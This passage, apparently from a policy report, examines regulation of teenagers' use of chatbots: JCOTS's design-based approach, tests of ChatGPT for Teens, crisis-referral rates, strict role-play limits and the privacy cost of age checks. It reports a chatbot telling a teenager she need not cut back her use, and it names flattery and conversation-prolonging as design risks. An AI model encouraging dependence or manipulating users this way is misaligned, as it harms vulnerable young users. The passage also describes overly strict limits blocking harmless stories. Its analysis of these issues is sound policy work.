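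They do assume that these features cause harm. JCOTS recommends regulating design instead of content, and identifies flattery, human-like behaviour, attempts to prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them as risks. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence of cause and effect across the population. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues with relationship-seeking chatbots gives this assumption some support, but its participants were adults.

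The institute's tests suggest that some rules are easier to carry out than others. ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role-play, which is fairly easy to recognise. But when a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her she didn't have to stop. Although that reply is hard to classify as encouraging dependence, a lonely teenager might take it as permission to carry on. Torney and Radesky also point out that teenagers can use ChatGPT's settings to make it warmer and more enthusiastic, which may work against the limits on how human it seems.

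Some responses to crises got worse after the launch. When messages called for crisis resources, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The institute warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused these changes.

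Strict rules can also block harmless uses. OpenAI's guidelines prohibit first-person violent role-play for teenagers even when it isn't graphic, which would seem to include a fight with a dragon. Blake and colleagues want developers to consider why a teenager is writing something as well as what it says. That could allow the dragon fight and still identify a teenager who uses a story to describe real abuse. But software would have to infer the teenager's state of mind, which is more sensitive information than a list of topics, and the inferences would sometimes be wrong.

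Age checks also reduce adults' privacy. When OpenAI announced that it might ask some users for ID, it called this "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. A developer could ask fewer adults for ID by giving everyone the more cautious version at first, much as JCOTS suggests. In the earlier example, the 8 minors whom the model missed would be protected, and the 46 adults it wrongly flagged would have to prove their age only if they wanted romance or a more human-like manner. The developer would still need a reliable age check for anyone who asked for those features, so all adults who wanted them would have to identify themselves.
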